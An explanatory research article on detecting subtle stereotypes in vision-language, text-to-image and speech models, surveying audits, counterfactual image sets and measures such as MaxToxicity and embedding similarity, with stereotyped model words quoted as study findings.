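# Subtle stereotypes in the outputs of multimodal AI models and how to detect them

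## What makes a stereotype in a model's output hard to see

Multimodal AI models take in or produce more than one kind of material, such as text, images and speech. People use them to describe photographs, answer questions about pictures and generate new pictures from written requests. Much of this output concerns people, and some of it follows stereotypes about the groups those people seem to belong to. A crude stereotype is obvious from a single output, but subtler ones are differences in frequency, emphasis or tone that can be detected only by generating many outputs under controlled conditions and comparing them across groups.

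A hypothetical audit shows why a stereotype can be hard to see. Suppose an assistant writes short profiles of people from photos, and a team wants to know whether it treats everyone alike. The team prepares 1,000 scenes, such as someone mending a bicycle or waiting for a bus. It makes ten versions of each scene that differ only in the person's perceived group, meaning the gender, race, age or other group a viewer would infer from the image, whatever the person's own identity. The assistant then writes 10,000 profiles, 1,000 for each group.

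In two profiles from the bicycle scene, the assistant describes a man of about thirty as a "resourceful cyclist who can track down any fault and put it right" and a man of about seventy as a "kind-hearted cyclist who never minds giving up an afternoon to help a neighbour." Neither profile is likely to draw a complaint.

Suppose words for kindness appear in 180 of the 1,000 profiles of the older man and 120 of the 1,000 profiles of the younger man. If the two profiles of each scene vary independently, about 158 scenes will have such words only for the older man and about 98 only for the younger man. A sceptic could therefore answer the bicycle pair with many pairs that show the opposite. Someone who reads twenty profiles from each group can expect to find such words in three or four profiles of the older man and two or three of the younger man, a difference too small to stand out. Over the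 full thousand, the gap is sixty profiles, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Where the input leaves the answer open

The assistant in the audit is a vision-language model, meaning a multimodal model that takes an image and text and answers in text. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents one such model, describes the usual design. An encoder turns the image into "vision tokens", which are lists of numbers in the same space as the model's numbers for words. These join the text of the request in a single stream, and the model predicts the text that follows. If $v$ stands for the vision tokens and $t_i$ for the $i$-th token of the answer, the probability of a whole answer (leaving the request out of the notation) is

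$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,v)$$

The introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that at each step, the software either samples a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one.

The photo shows a bicycle, so the model gives "bicycle" a high probability. But there is no evidence in the photo of whether the man is resourceful or kind. The model still gives each of those words a probability, based on its training, that depends on everything in $v$, including the man's apparent age. A stereotype can enter here as a shift of a few percentage points between two words that would both be fine. Sampling turns that shift into a difference in how often each word appears, but if the software always picks the most likely token, a narrow lead can be enough to give one group the same word every time.

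A stereotype can also lie in which details a model mentions. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) compares captioning with the older task of tagging every object in a picture from a fixed list. A caption covers only what is salient, which is a subjective choice. It also attaches adjectives and verbs to particular people, and it draws on an open vocabulary, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. In the paper's hypothetical examples, a system's vision component might treat a football as salient only beside a masculine-looking person. The language component might produce a gender stereotype once a caption begins "A woman". Together, the two might mention a paintbrush only when the hand holding it has light skin.

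Text-to-image models have the opposite problem, because they must turn a few written words into a complete picture. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how these models settle details that a prompt leaves open, such as gender, age, ethnicity, clothing colour, number of people, background and time of day. Unlike a sentence, a picture of a person cannot leave most of these out. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for any attribute in the image that the prompt did not imply. A prompt for "a doctor" may keep producing a man in a white coat, and a prompt for "a wedding cake" may keep producing a tall, tiered white one. Each picture is a fair answer to its prompt, and the problem is the repetition. The default may also be hard to override. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tests models on 1,831 sets of prompts. When all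 three images from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, models followed 97% of requests that agreed with it and 54% of requests that contradicted it.

### Bias, stereotype and harm

Three words need keeping apart, because a finding about one of them is often reported as a finding about another.

*Bias*, as a measurement, is a difference between groups in what a model produces. The difference between 180 and 120 is a bias in this sense. A tendency to mention the weather more often for one group would also be a bias, though it matches no belief people hold about any group. Wang and colleagues object that much of the earlier work on captioning reported "bias" without specifying what was wrong.

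A *stereotype* is a generalised belief about a social group, applied to a person because they belong to that group. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) distinguishes this from an impression, which is a characteristic inferred about one individual. "This man looks kind" is an impression, but it becomes a stereotype when it is based on his age. An output is stereotyped if its text or image applies the generalisation, whether or not the model believes anything. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions. Stereotyping presents members of a group as similar to one another and different from other groups, and it treats the trait as a mark of truly belonging. In this account, the trait may be negative, neutral or positive.

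A *subtle stereotype* is a stereotyped pattern that no single output shows plainly and that appears when many outputs are compared.

*Representational harm* is harm done by how a group is portrayed, as distinct from harm done by denying its members a job, loan or service. Stereotyping, erasing or demeaning a group can all cause it. Corvi and colleagues distinguish a system's behaviour, here the profile it produces, from the resulting harm, which they define as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. An audit of outputs measures only the behaviour. It can establish that profiles attribute more kindness and less skill to older men, but showing that this causes harm needs a further argument, and people dispute how that argument should go.

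### Warmth and competence

Social psychology offers a way to describe what a stereotype is about. The stereotype content model, set out in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002), holds that beliefs about groups vary mainly along two dimensions. *Warmth* answers the question whether these people mean well. *Competence* answers whether they have the means to reach their goals. Across nine samples of raters the paper found that many stereotypes were mixed, high on one dimension and low on the other, and it ties each combination to an emotion:

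| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | pity | admiration |
| **Low warmth** | contempt | envy |

Raters often place rich people in the envy cell and older people in the pity cell. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-image models, reports that disabled people are also often seen as warm but not competent.

Mixed stereotypes are awkward for any method that scores text from bad to good. "Resourceful" and "kind-hearted" are both good, so the bicycle profiles come out level. For this reason *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) scores the two dimensions separately. It represents a description as a vector $x$, builds one unit vector $w$ from words for warmth and another, $c$, from words for competence, and finds the point on the plane of $w$ and $c$ that lies nearest to $x$:

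$$\hat{x}=\alpha_w(x)\,w+\alpha_c(x)\,c$$

The two coefficients are the description's warmth and competence scores. On such a scale the bicycle profiles should separate.

Ratings of warmth and competence can miss differences in how people describe two groups. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) cites research in which Americans rated nurses and doctors similarly high on both, but in their own words described nurses mostly in terms of warmth and doctors mostly in terms of competence. Nicolas and Caliskan also asked three language models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. Warmth and competence covered only about 54% of the answers from two of the models and 63% from the third. Adding dimensions such as status, beliefs, appearance, emotion, health and geographic origin raised the coverage to between 88% and 94%. The exact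 shares may differ in newer models, but an auditor who looks only for warmth and competence should still expect to miss some stereotypes.

### Five ways of escaping notice

The first difficulty is that every output is acceptable alone, as in the bicycle pair. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives the example of language models that refer to "women doctors", as if a doctor were otherwise a man. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey, compares "She daydreams about being a doctor" with "He pursues his dream of being a doctor". Either sentence could be true of somebody, so a reader would need to compare a few hundred sentences about women with a few hundred about men to tell whether the difference in verbs reflects a stereotype.

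A stereotype is harder to see when it is flattering. In the audit, for example, a model might describe one older face after another as "wise". *True and Moral by Repetition*, a psychological study of positive stereotypes, observes that where norms condemn negative remarks about a group, people may compensate by stressing its good points, as in "women are caring". Something similar may happen in models. Nicolas and Caliskan found that associations were positive on average in the two chatbots with safeguards and roughly neutral in a base model without them. They suggest the safeguards as a possible reason, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

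A stereotype can also lie in what a model leaves out, as when the older man's profile praises his patience but doesn't mention his skill with a spanner. In *Stereotyping by Omission*, Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found that participants with mixed information about somebody, such as clever but unkind, preferred to pass on the good half and drop the bad. Similarly, the negative content in reported stereotypes of ten ethnic and national groups faded over 75 years, while the neutral and positive content stayed. In *The innuendo effect*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske found that people who heard only praise on one dimension inferred something bad about the dimension left out. The speakers in these studies wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, but readers of a model's profile can draw the same inference whether or not the model has such a motive.

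A model can also make the members of a group seem alike. The younger man's thousand profiles might contain forty different hobbies, and the older man's only nine, with gardening by far the most common. Lin and Li list this as "homogeneity bias". No single profile is wrong, since plenty of older men do garden, and counting only gardening would miss most of the difference in variety. Some sameness is unrelated to groups. Wang and colleagues note that a common way of training captioning systems produces generic captions for many different images. The evidence of bias is therefore a narrower range for one group than for another in the same scenes.

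Finally, two outputs may have the same content but differ in quality or tone. Both profiles say that the man is mending a bicycle, but one uses three precise sentences and the other a single vague, cheery one. Lin and Li describe research in which language models used different vocabulary and style in reference letters for women and men. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) treats a model's failure to perform equally well for different groups as a separate kind of harm, one to the quality of service. Such a failure is also a subtle stereotype only if the weaker or simpler text matches a belief about the group, for instance that older people cannot follow technical detail.

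### Why filters and lists miss them

Developers commonly screen outputs with a toxicity filter, a classifier that flags abusive or hateful text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) included one such filter, Llama Guard 3, in a comparison on 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets. The texts ranged from open hate speech to stereotypes and sentences that tie a gender to an occupation. Majumdar and colleagues describe such filters as effective for moderating AI systems but report that they fail to capture subtle social biases.

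Better detectors are possible, and small models trained for the purpose did well in the same comparison. But every such detector scores one text at a time, and the stereotype appears only across the whole collection. "A kind-hearted cyclist" contains nothing to flag, so even a perfect filter would correctly pass all 10,000 profiles.

A test built on a dataset of known stereotypes, such as StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, can find only the stereotypes that people wrote down. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. The interviewees knew of such instruments, but no single one was used by more than a couple of them. One doubted that a ready-made set of stereotypes about race would turn up in the specific system under test. Harvey and colleagues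 add that an instrument that measures negative stereotypes well may do badly on neutral and positive ones. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these complaints are, but a fixed list still misses associations that nobody would have thought to include, such as "gives up an afternoon to help a neighbour". Finding these takes open-set detection, which searches for biased patterns without starting from a fixed list of groups and associations.

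The steps of such a search have to be done in order, because an early mistake spoils the later ones. The auditor starts with the stereotypes that researchers have already found in answers about people, which give some idea of what to expect and how large the differences tend to be. The auditor then chooses images and prompts that isolate the cue, so that differences in the profiles cannot come from the lighting. The next step is to look for patterns not already on record, using different tools for written answers and generated images. Refusals and bland, neutral answers need separate treatment, since a model that declines to describe some people leaves a gap in the counts. After that, the auditor tests whether each difference is real. It is worth arguing over whether a difference is a stereotype and whether it does harm only if it passes this test.

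## Stereotypes found in answers about people

Several research teams have run audits much like the hypothetical one, some with millions of outputs. They found stereotypes in the words that vision-language models use for different groups, in the traits the models infer from a face or a background, and in how closely the stories about one group resemble each other. Some work also covers models that answer spoken questions. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and have been replaced by newer ones, so the figures are a better guide to the patterns an auditor may find than to how common those patterns are today.

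### Word choice

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these audits, with more than 57 million responses to about 171,000 synthetic pictures of people at work. The pictures come in counterfactual sets, in which the images match in everything except the perceived group of the person shown. One set might show the same florist twelve times, once for each combination of six races and two genders. Other sets combine gender or race with five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Five small open models from 2023 and 2024 (BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-Gemma and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5) answered the same prompts three times for every image. GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024, answered the main prompts about a sample of the images.

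None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or body type. One asked for a plain description, another for a backstory, and two asked for five keywords, one on the person's "characteristics" and the other on their "personality traits". A photo gives hardly any evidence about personality, so the last is an attribute-inferring prompt, one that asks the model to guess something about the person shown.

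To find the words that set a group apart, Howard and colleagues used a measure called pointwise mutual information, which picks out words that appear more often for one group than their overall frequency would predict. They then used GPT-4o as a model judge (a language model that labels or scores the outputs of another model) to select the words that could reinforce a stereotype. In a manual check, 82% of its selections were right. These are a few of the words:

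| Person shown | Words used disproportionately often |
|---|---|
| Black man | streetwise, low-income, rapper (LLaVA-7b); basketball, saxophone, laborer (GPT-4o) |
| Black woman | bossy, curvy (LLaVA-7b); sassy, diva (LLaVA-13b); braids, jazz, malaria (GPT-4o) |
| Young Asian person | conscientious, polite, accountant (LLaVA-7b); calligraphy, tea, samurai (GPT-4o) |
| Old man | wise, sage, crank (LLaVA-7b); frugal, grumpy, forgetful (BakLLaVA) |
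| Obese Latino person | lazy, unprofessional, bossy (BakLLaVA); sedentary, unhealthy (LLaVA-13b) |

Many of these words are harmless or even flattering on their own. The lists for Black men and Black women share words about poverty, but "rapper" and "jail" come from the men's lists and "sassy" and "curvy" from the women's. Pooling the genders would make both patterns harder for an auditor to see. A word can rank high on such a list and still be rare. Howard and colleagues found that most outputs portrayed race and gender neutrally.

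The difference in words for competence was broader. In all the models, images of obese people and old people produced the fewest such words in answers to the "characteristics" prompt. Each answer has only five keywords, so a few extreme outputs could hardly have moved the averages. The difference must be spread across many ordinary answers, as it is in the invented profiles that praise the older cyclist's kindness but don't mention his skill.

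When the prompt asked for a number, such as a job performance rating from 1 to 10, most differences between groups disappeared, but differences by body size remained. The models tended to rate obese people as worse at their jobs, less competent, less warm and more likely to make a poor first impression at an interview. This differs from the stereotype of older people as warm but less competent.

Some groups also got less text. LLaVA-7b's backstories for White women were on average three times as long as its backstories for Indian women. A search for biased words would miss this difference.

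Smaller studies have found that models name some races and treat another as the default. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared model-written texts about Black and white people in ten closely matched images. The texts often used "Black" and "African-American" but never called anyone white. Texts about Black people also used "urban" and "diverse" more, and tended to give them backstories with a hard childhood. For example, LLaVA's story about a Black runner began "Zavier grew up in a low-income neighborhood with limited opportunities." *When AI Describes Race?* found the same default in captions of Brazilian people, so the pattern is not limited to American pictures.

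In the second pattern, the prompt invites a comparison and the model bases it on skin colour. In *Brown Like Chocolate*, Yongsatianchot and Sailamul asked GPT and Gemini models to compare people in synthetic images to desserts and drinks. The models linked darker-skinned people with brown foods, and the link was stronger when the prompt was in Thai, so an audit in English alone would have underestimated it.

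### Small averages and a few very bad answers

Howard and colleagues also measured how far the worst answer in a set of matched images departs from the best. They scored every answer with Perspective, a classifier that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1. If $t_{c,g}$ is the score of the answer about group $g$ in counterfactual set $c$, then

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c=\max_g t_{c,g}-\min_g t_{c,g}$$

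Suppose nine answers about a florist score 0.05 and the tenth scores 0.45. The set's MaxToxicity is 0.40. The measure captures only unequal treatment, so ten offensive answers with the same score would have a MaxToxicity of 0.

The next table gives results for the sets that vary gender and physical characteristics. Each cell shows the mean over all sets, then the 90th percentile.

| Model | Plain description | Five characteristics | Five personality traits |
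|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.49 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.11 / 0.29 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.39 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.16 |

The two figures differ so much because most sets contain no offensive answer. For example, suppose 85 of 100 sets score 0.05 because every answer is harmless, and the other 15 score 0.50 because one answer contains an insult. The harmless sets bring the mean down to about 0.12, which looks reassuring, but the 90th percentile is 0.50.

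Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, and their judgements matched the classifier's almost perfectly when they used 0.3 as the cut-off for potentially offensive text. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a set with a MaxToxicity of 0.40 must contain an answer that scores at least 0.40. By this standard, about a tenth of LLaVA-7b's sets under the "characteristics" prompt contained at least one answer that a reader might find offensive.

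MaxToxicity has two weaknesses as a measure of bias. The models sample their words at random, so the answers in a set would differ somewhat even if a model treated every group alike. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will also usually be wider in a set of 30 than in a set of ten, so sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

Looking at which group gets the worst answer reveals more. Each set in the table has ten images, two of them of obese people. If body size made no difference, those two would produce the highest score in about 20% of sets. Among the sets in the top tenth, they produced it 60% to 80% of the time. In the sets that varied race and gender, two of the twelve images (17%) showed Black people, and these accounted for 40% to 50% of the worst cases.

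Vocabulary probably explains part of the result for obese people. A model asked for a person's characteristics may name what is visible. For a young or tattooed person, the obvious word is neutral, but for an obese person it may be "fat" or "chubby", which a toxicity classifier is likely to treat as an insult. The classifier's separate insult scores fit this explanation. When the prompt asked for "personality traits" instead of "characteristics", so that body size was no longer a sensible answer, the 90th percentile of the gap in LLaVA-13b's insult scores fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

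BakLLaVA's figure rose from 0.36 to 0.51, probably because the model was inferring character from weight, as its words "lazy" and "arrogant" suggest. The prompt was about personality, so a description of what is visible cannot explain the rise. The same headline figure can come from blunt description in one model and from a stereotype in another, so an auditor has to read the worst answers to tell which.

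GPT-4o's scores were lower, but it refused to answer questions about obese people roughly five times as often as questions about others, which removed some of the answers most likely to score badly. When the team repeated the test on 4,934 real photographs, the answers about Black people were again the most toxic in BakLLaVA and LLaVA-7b, but the gap was slight or absent in the other three open models. The race result therefore depends on the model, but synthetic images alone don't explain it.

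### Attractiveness

Studies of race and gender tend to overlook body size and attractiveness. Psychologists have long known of an "attractiveness halo effect", in which people credit good-looking strangers with unrelated virtues such as intelligence. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models for this effect, including Gemma 3, Qwen2 and Pixtral, with sizes from 4 to 13 billion parameters.

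They used photos of 462 people, each in two versions, one of them altered with a popular beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less so. The models answered questions about all 924 images in 91 scenarios. Each scenario offered two options, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, and allowed no third answer. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the team used four versions of each question and ran each version three times. The score of a face $x$ in scenario $i$ is the share of these twelve answers that chose the option the team had marked as stereotyped:

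$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\text{number of stereotyped answers}}{12}$$

A face described as confident in nine of the twelve answers scores 0.75. The team then tested whether scores were distributed differently for the filtered and unfiltered faces.

The models' answers differed significantly between filtered and unfiltered faces in 83.8% of scenarios on average, from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek, according to the paper's results table. The abstract gives an average of 86.2%. At the study's threshold, chance would produce about one such difference in 91 scenarios. In the 33 scenarios that set a good trait against a bad one, the average was 92.6% in the table and 94.8% in the abstract. The difference favoured the filtered face in all but four cases across all the models.

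The percentages count scenarios with a detectable difference but don't measure its size. With 462 faces on each side, the test could detect a fairly small shift. Gulati and colleagues note that, besides changing attractiveness, such filters make people look younger and make faces from different racial groups more alike, so some of the effect may come from apparent age. The forced choice also rules out "I can't tell", which would be the best answer to most of these questions. Gulati and colleagues reply that people will ask general-purpose models such questions anyway.

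The effect was stronger for women than for men in all seven models. In five of them, the filter also widened the differences between women and men. Such effects are a problem for any audit of other groups, because if the older cyclist also looks less attractive in the pictures, a difference in the profiles could come from either age or attractiveness.

The dataset's licence prohibits sending the photos to commercial services, so these results cover only open models. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) examined 13,200 generated faces and found that text-to-image models also tended to link attractiveness with intelligence and trustworthiness.

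### Surroundings

A photo usually shows where somebody is, and the place may suggest a religion, a country or an income. While the hypothetical audit changes the person in a fixed scene, *Cultural counterfactuals*, a write-up from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes changing the background behind the same person. The team generated pictures of people, inserted them into real photographs and discarded any image whose setting was no longer recognisable. This left 59,827 images in 10,331 sets. Each background suggests one of six religions, eight countries or three income levels. Five open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, gave more than nine million responses.

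One measure compares the keywords a model gives for the same person in two settings. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two lists of five keywords share three words, they contain seven different words, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. A lower overlap means that the background changed the description more.

Another measure uses prompts that ask for a recommended salary or rent. For each set $s$ of images of one person, the team took the mean recommendation $\bar X_s$ and subtracted the recommendation $X_{s,c}$ for context $c$. It then averaged over all the sets:

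$$\bar D_c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(\bar X_s-X_{s,c}\right)$$

Suppose a model recommends a salary of $52,000 for a woman pictured outside low-income housing, $55,000 outside middle-income housing and $58,000 outside high-income housing. The mean is $55,000, so this set contributes a $3,000 shortfall for the low-income context. Her race and gender cannot explain the shortfall, because all three pictures show the same woman.

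Thoughtworks found that backgrounds shifted the recommended salaries and rents, but the direction varied by model. The most toxic answers clustered around certain religions and low-income settings. The write-up does not give the size of these effects, so readers cannot tell from it whether a background matters more or less than a face.

Some of the shifts may be reasonable, since rents are lower in poor neighbourhoods and wages differ between France and India. Religion is a cleaner test, because a mosque or a church behind somebody is no evidence of what they should earn. A model may also treat people alike only because it does not recognise the settings, so the team first tested whether the models could identify each context. The models were worst at judging income, so a small difference between rich and poor settings is hard to interpret.

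*Bias in the Picture* instead uses 1,343 questions paired with ordinary news images, and also finds that visual context systematically shifts open-ended answers. News images are closer to what people upload, but the person and the setting vary together, so their effects are harder to separate.

*A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* found that descriptions of blue images scored lower on competence than descriptions of red ones in every model tested. Models associated red with words like "strong" and "competitive", and white with "clean" and "expertise". A standard sentiment score showed no consistent difference between the colours, which supports scoring competence separately from sentiment. The risk for an auditor is that an image editor gives one group bluer clothes or a bluer background, which could lower that group's competence scores.

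Colour can also trigger a gender stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measured how strongly models internally associate an ambiguous image with women or men, and found that a cue such as pink shifts the association. Later layers then weaken the signal for women before it reaches the answer. An audit of outputs could therefore miss an association that exists inside the model and might appear under a different prompt.

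The same paper traces these gender associations to the part of the model that encodes images, because text alone did not produce the same pattern. Howard and colleagues, however, found evidence that the language model also contributes to biased outputs. When they gave the underlying language models a written description in place of each picture, the resulting MaxToxicity scores correlated with those of the full vision-language models at between 0.50 and 0.77. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns gender cues inside the model and the second concerns toxic text. Together they suggest that correcting only the language model or only the image encoder would leave some stereotypes in place.

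### Sameness

Homogeneity bias requires a different kind of measurement because it shows in how closely the answers about one group resemble each other. Lin and Li cite GPT-4 stories that repeatedly associated Chinese characters with kung fu and described Latina women with adjectives like "vibrant". Counting those words works only after somebody has noticed them. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) introduced a measure that needs no list of words.

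It starts with a model that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but in a simplified example, three stories about one group might have the embeddings (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The first and second have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.4. The average is about 0.47. If another group's stories averaged 0.60, they would be more alike than these.

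In the hypothetical audit, the 1,000 profiles of the older man would form 499,500 pairs. Every group appears in the same scenes, so the scenes could not cause a higher average for one group.

In *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals*, Lee and Jeon (2024) asked GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 for 50-word stories about computer-generated faces and measured how similar the stories were. Two stories with a similarity of 0.97 were both about a woman called Maya who starts a community garden in a bustling city. In a pair with a similarity of 0.12, one story was about a man who finds an old map in an attic and the other was about a man who sketches inventions in a café. A pair at 0.55 still had a good deal in common, including the bustling city, so the measure partly reflects the model's general storytelling habits.

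GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 all wrote more uniform stories about Black women than about Black men, by 0.63, 0.15 and 0.40 standard deviations of the similarity scores respectively. Their stories were also more uniform for faces with more typically Black features, by 0.04, 0.15 and 0.08. This second gap was as large as the one between women and men only in GPT-4 Turbo. It may simply reflect uncertainty about race, because human raters had not agreed on the race of some of the less typical faces. If the models were also inconsistent, they would have written more varied stories about those faces, which would lower the average similarity.

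Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, used photographs of real people with neutral expressions, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 50 stories per photo about the person's typical day. All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. Stories were also more uniform when the faces looked more typically feminine or masculine.

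The result for race contradicted what the researchers expected. Stories about White people were more uniform than stories about Black people in three of the models, and the fourth showed no significant difference. *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), an earlier study of GPT-4V, had found the reverse. The effect of typically Black features did not carry over to the photographs either. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 were tested in both experiments, but with photographs GPT-4 Turbo showed no such effect and Llama 3.2 showed the opposite. On this evidence, the finding that stories about women are more uniform is fairly solid, but the direction of the difference for race depends on the images, the prompt or the model.

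Varied stories can still contain a stereotype. In the experiment with photographs, all four models wrote about basketball more often for Black people, even though their stories about Black people were at least as varied as those about White people. An auditor therefore needs to measure both how varied the stories are and how often they contain stereotypes.

Homogeneity bias may arise because models are more certain of the next word when they write about some groups, so random sampling produces less varied text about them. Lee and Jeon (2025) tested this explanation in six text-only models in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*. They found the bias but very little evidence that differences in certainty caused it. If the same is true of vision-language models, more random sampling would make all the stories more varied without closing the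 gap in variety between groups.

### Voice

A spoken question carries information that its transcript does not, such as the speaker's accent and apparent gender. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adapts BBQ, an existing set of written questions, to test whether this information affects a model's answers. BBQ describes situations involving members of different groups and asks questions that may elicit stereotyped answers. For instance, a passage might mention a young man and an old man in a phone shop and ask which of them could not work his new phone. If the passage gives no clue, the only correct answer is that nobody can tell.

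Choi and colleagues turned every passage into speech under controlled voice conditions, which lets them distinguish bias caused by the content of a question from bias caused by the sound of the speaker's voice. A model shows the first kind if it blames an old man in the passage whichever voice reads it, and the second if its answers change when a different speaker reads the same words.

Of the two models tested, LLaMA-Omni was sensitive to the voice, which amplified its gender and accent biases, while Qwen2-Audio largely ignored the voice but still followed the content. The contrast shows that sensitivity to the speaker is avoidable, but two models are too few to establish which design feature makes the difference. Accent effects may also arise partly because a model mishears unfamiliar accents and therefore answers worse, which is unfair to the speaker but not necessarily a stereotype.

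A speaker's apparent identity can also change how a model judges their remarks. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, asked four open models to rate the politeness and offensiveness of remarks, and indicated the speaker's race and gender either in words or with an image. The models were far more likely to rate a remark as very offensive when the text attributed it to a Black speaker. The bias was much stronger with written cues than with images. An audit that states the group in the prompt may therefore overestimate the bias that occurs when a user only uploads a photo.

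### How the question and the model change the result

A small change in a prompt's wording can determine whether a stereotype appears. LLaVA-13b's 90th percentile for MaxToxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.15 when the prompt said "personality traits" instead of "characteristics". Similarly, the models that described Black and white people in very different words gave them much the same job ratings.

Newer models show the same dependence. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the faces in real photos to produce 480 images covering six occupations and ten demographic groups. Five recent models then had to choose between two people, guess somebody's social and economic position, or recommend a salary. Differences between groups persisted, but they varied substantially from task to task. A model that passes a test with one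 prompt may fail with another, so the team in the hypothetical audit would need to use the wording that its assistant uses in practice.

Results also do not carry over reliably from one model to another. Backgrounds raised salaries in one model and lowered them in another, and the direction of homogeneity bias for race was unstable. The findings that recur most consistently are lower regard for obese people, a preference for attractive faces and more uniform stories about women. Each comes mainly from one or two research groups and from models that are no longer current.

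### Groups that studies leave out

Studies in this area usually leave out non-binary people. Howard and colleagues included only women and men, as did Gulati and colleagues. *VIGNETTE*, by Raj, Wei and colleagues, is one of the largest benchmarks, with more than 30 million images. It covers over 160 identities, including 14 under race and ethnicity, but lists only "woman" and "man" under gender and sex.

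Some research covers religion, disability and sexual orientation. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) was an early attempt to go beyond race and gender, and it lists further ethnic minorities, sexual identities and gender identities as groups still to add. *VLBiasBench* (2024) has categories for disability, religion, nationality and economic status. Its published comparison covers mostly older models such as BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy on its closed questions does not measure differences in tone or variety.

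Even fewer studies test combinations of groups. Gulati and colleagues drew their faces from two collections, one with several races but people of similar ages and the other with three age groups but no racial diversity, so they could test age and race separately but not how models treat an old Black woman, for example. Lee and colleagues compared only Black and White Americans. Howard and colleagues used only English and describe their view of stereotypes as North American, and the stronger associations in Thai suggest that this matters. The ten groups in the hypothetical audit would also leave gaps. If none of them includes wheelchair users, for example, the 10,000 profiles won't show how the assistant describes them.

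## Choosing images and prompts that isolate the cue

An auditor can attribute a difference in profiles to perceived group only if nothing else in the pictures varies with that group. Everyday photos don't meet this condition because, for example, women and men tend to appear with different objects and in different places. An auditor can use such photos anyway, generate matched pictures, or edit real photos so that only the face changes. The auditor also needs to choose the prompt as carefully as the images.

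### Ordinary photographs

Ordinary photos are the most realistic option. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 of them from Google Images for *VisBias*, ten for each combination of two genders, five races and seven occupations. They deliberately kept the variety in backgrounds, lighting and clothes because users' own photos vary in the same ways.

This variety makes the results hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues looked for words that models used disproportionately for one group, Gemini 1.5 Pro's list for Black people included "embiid" and its list for white people included "nowitzki", the surnames of two basketball players. Several models' lists for white people included "pasta", and several lists for Asian people included "desk" and "laptop". A model might mention a laptop because of a stereotype or because there is one in the photo. Ten photos per combination are too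 few for such chance differences in content to cancel out.

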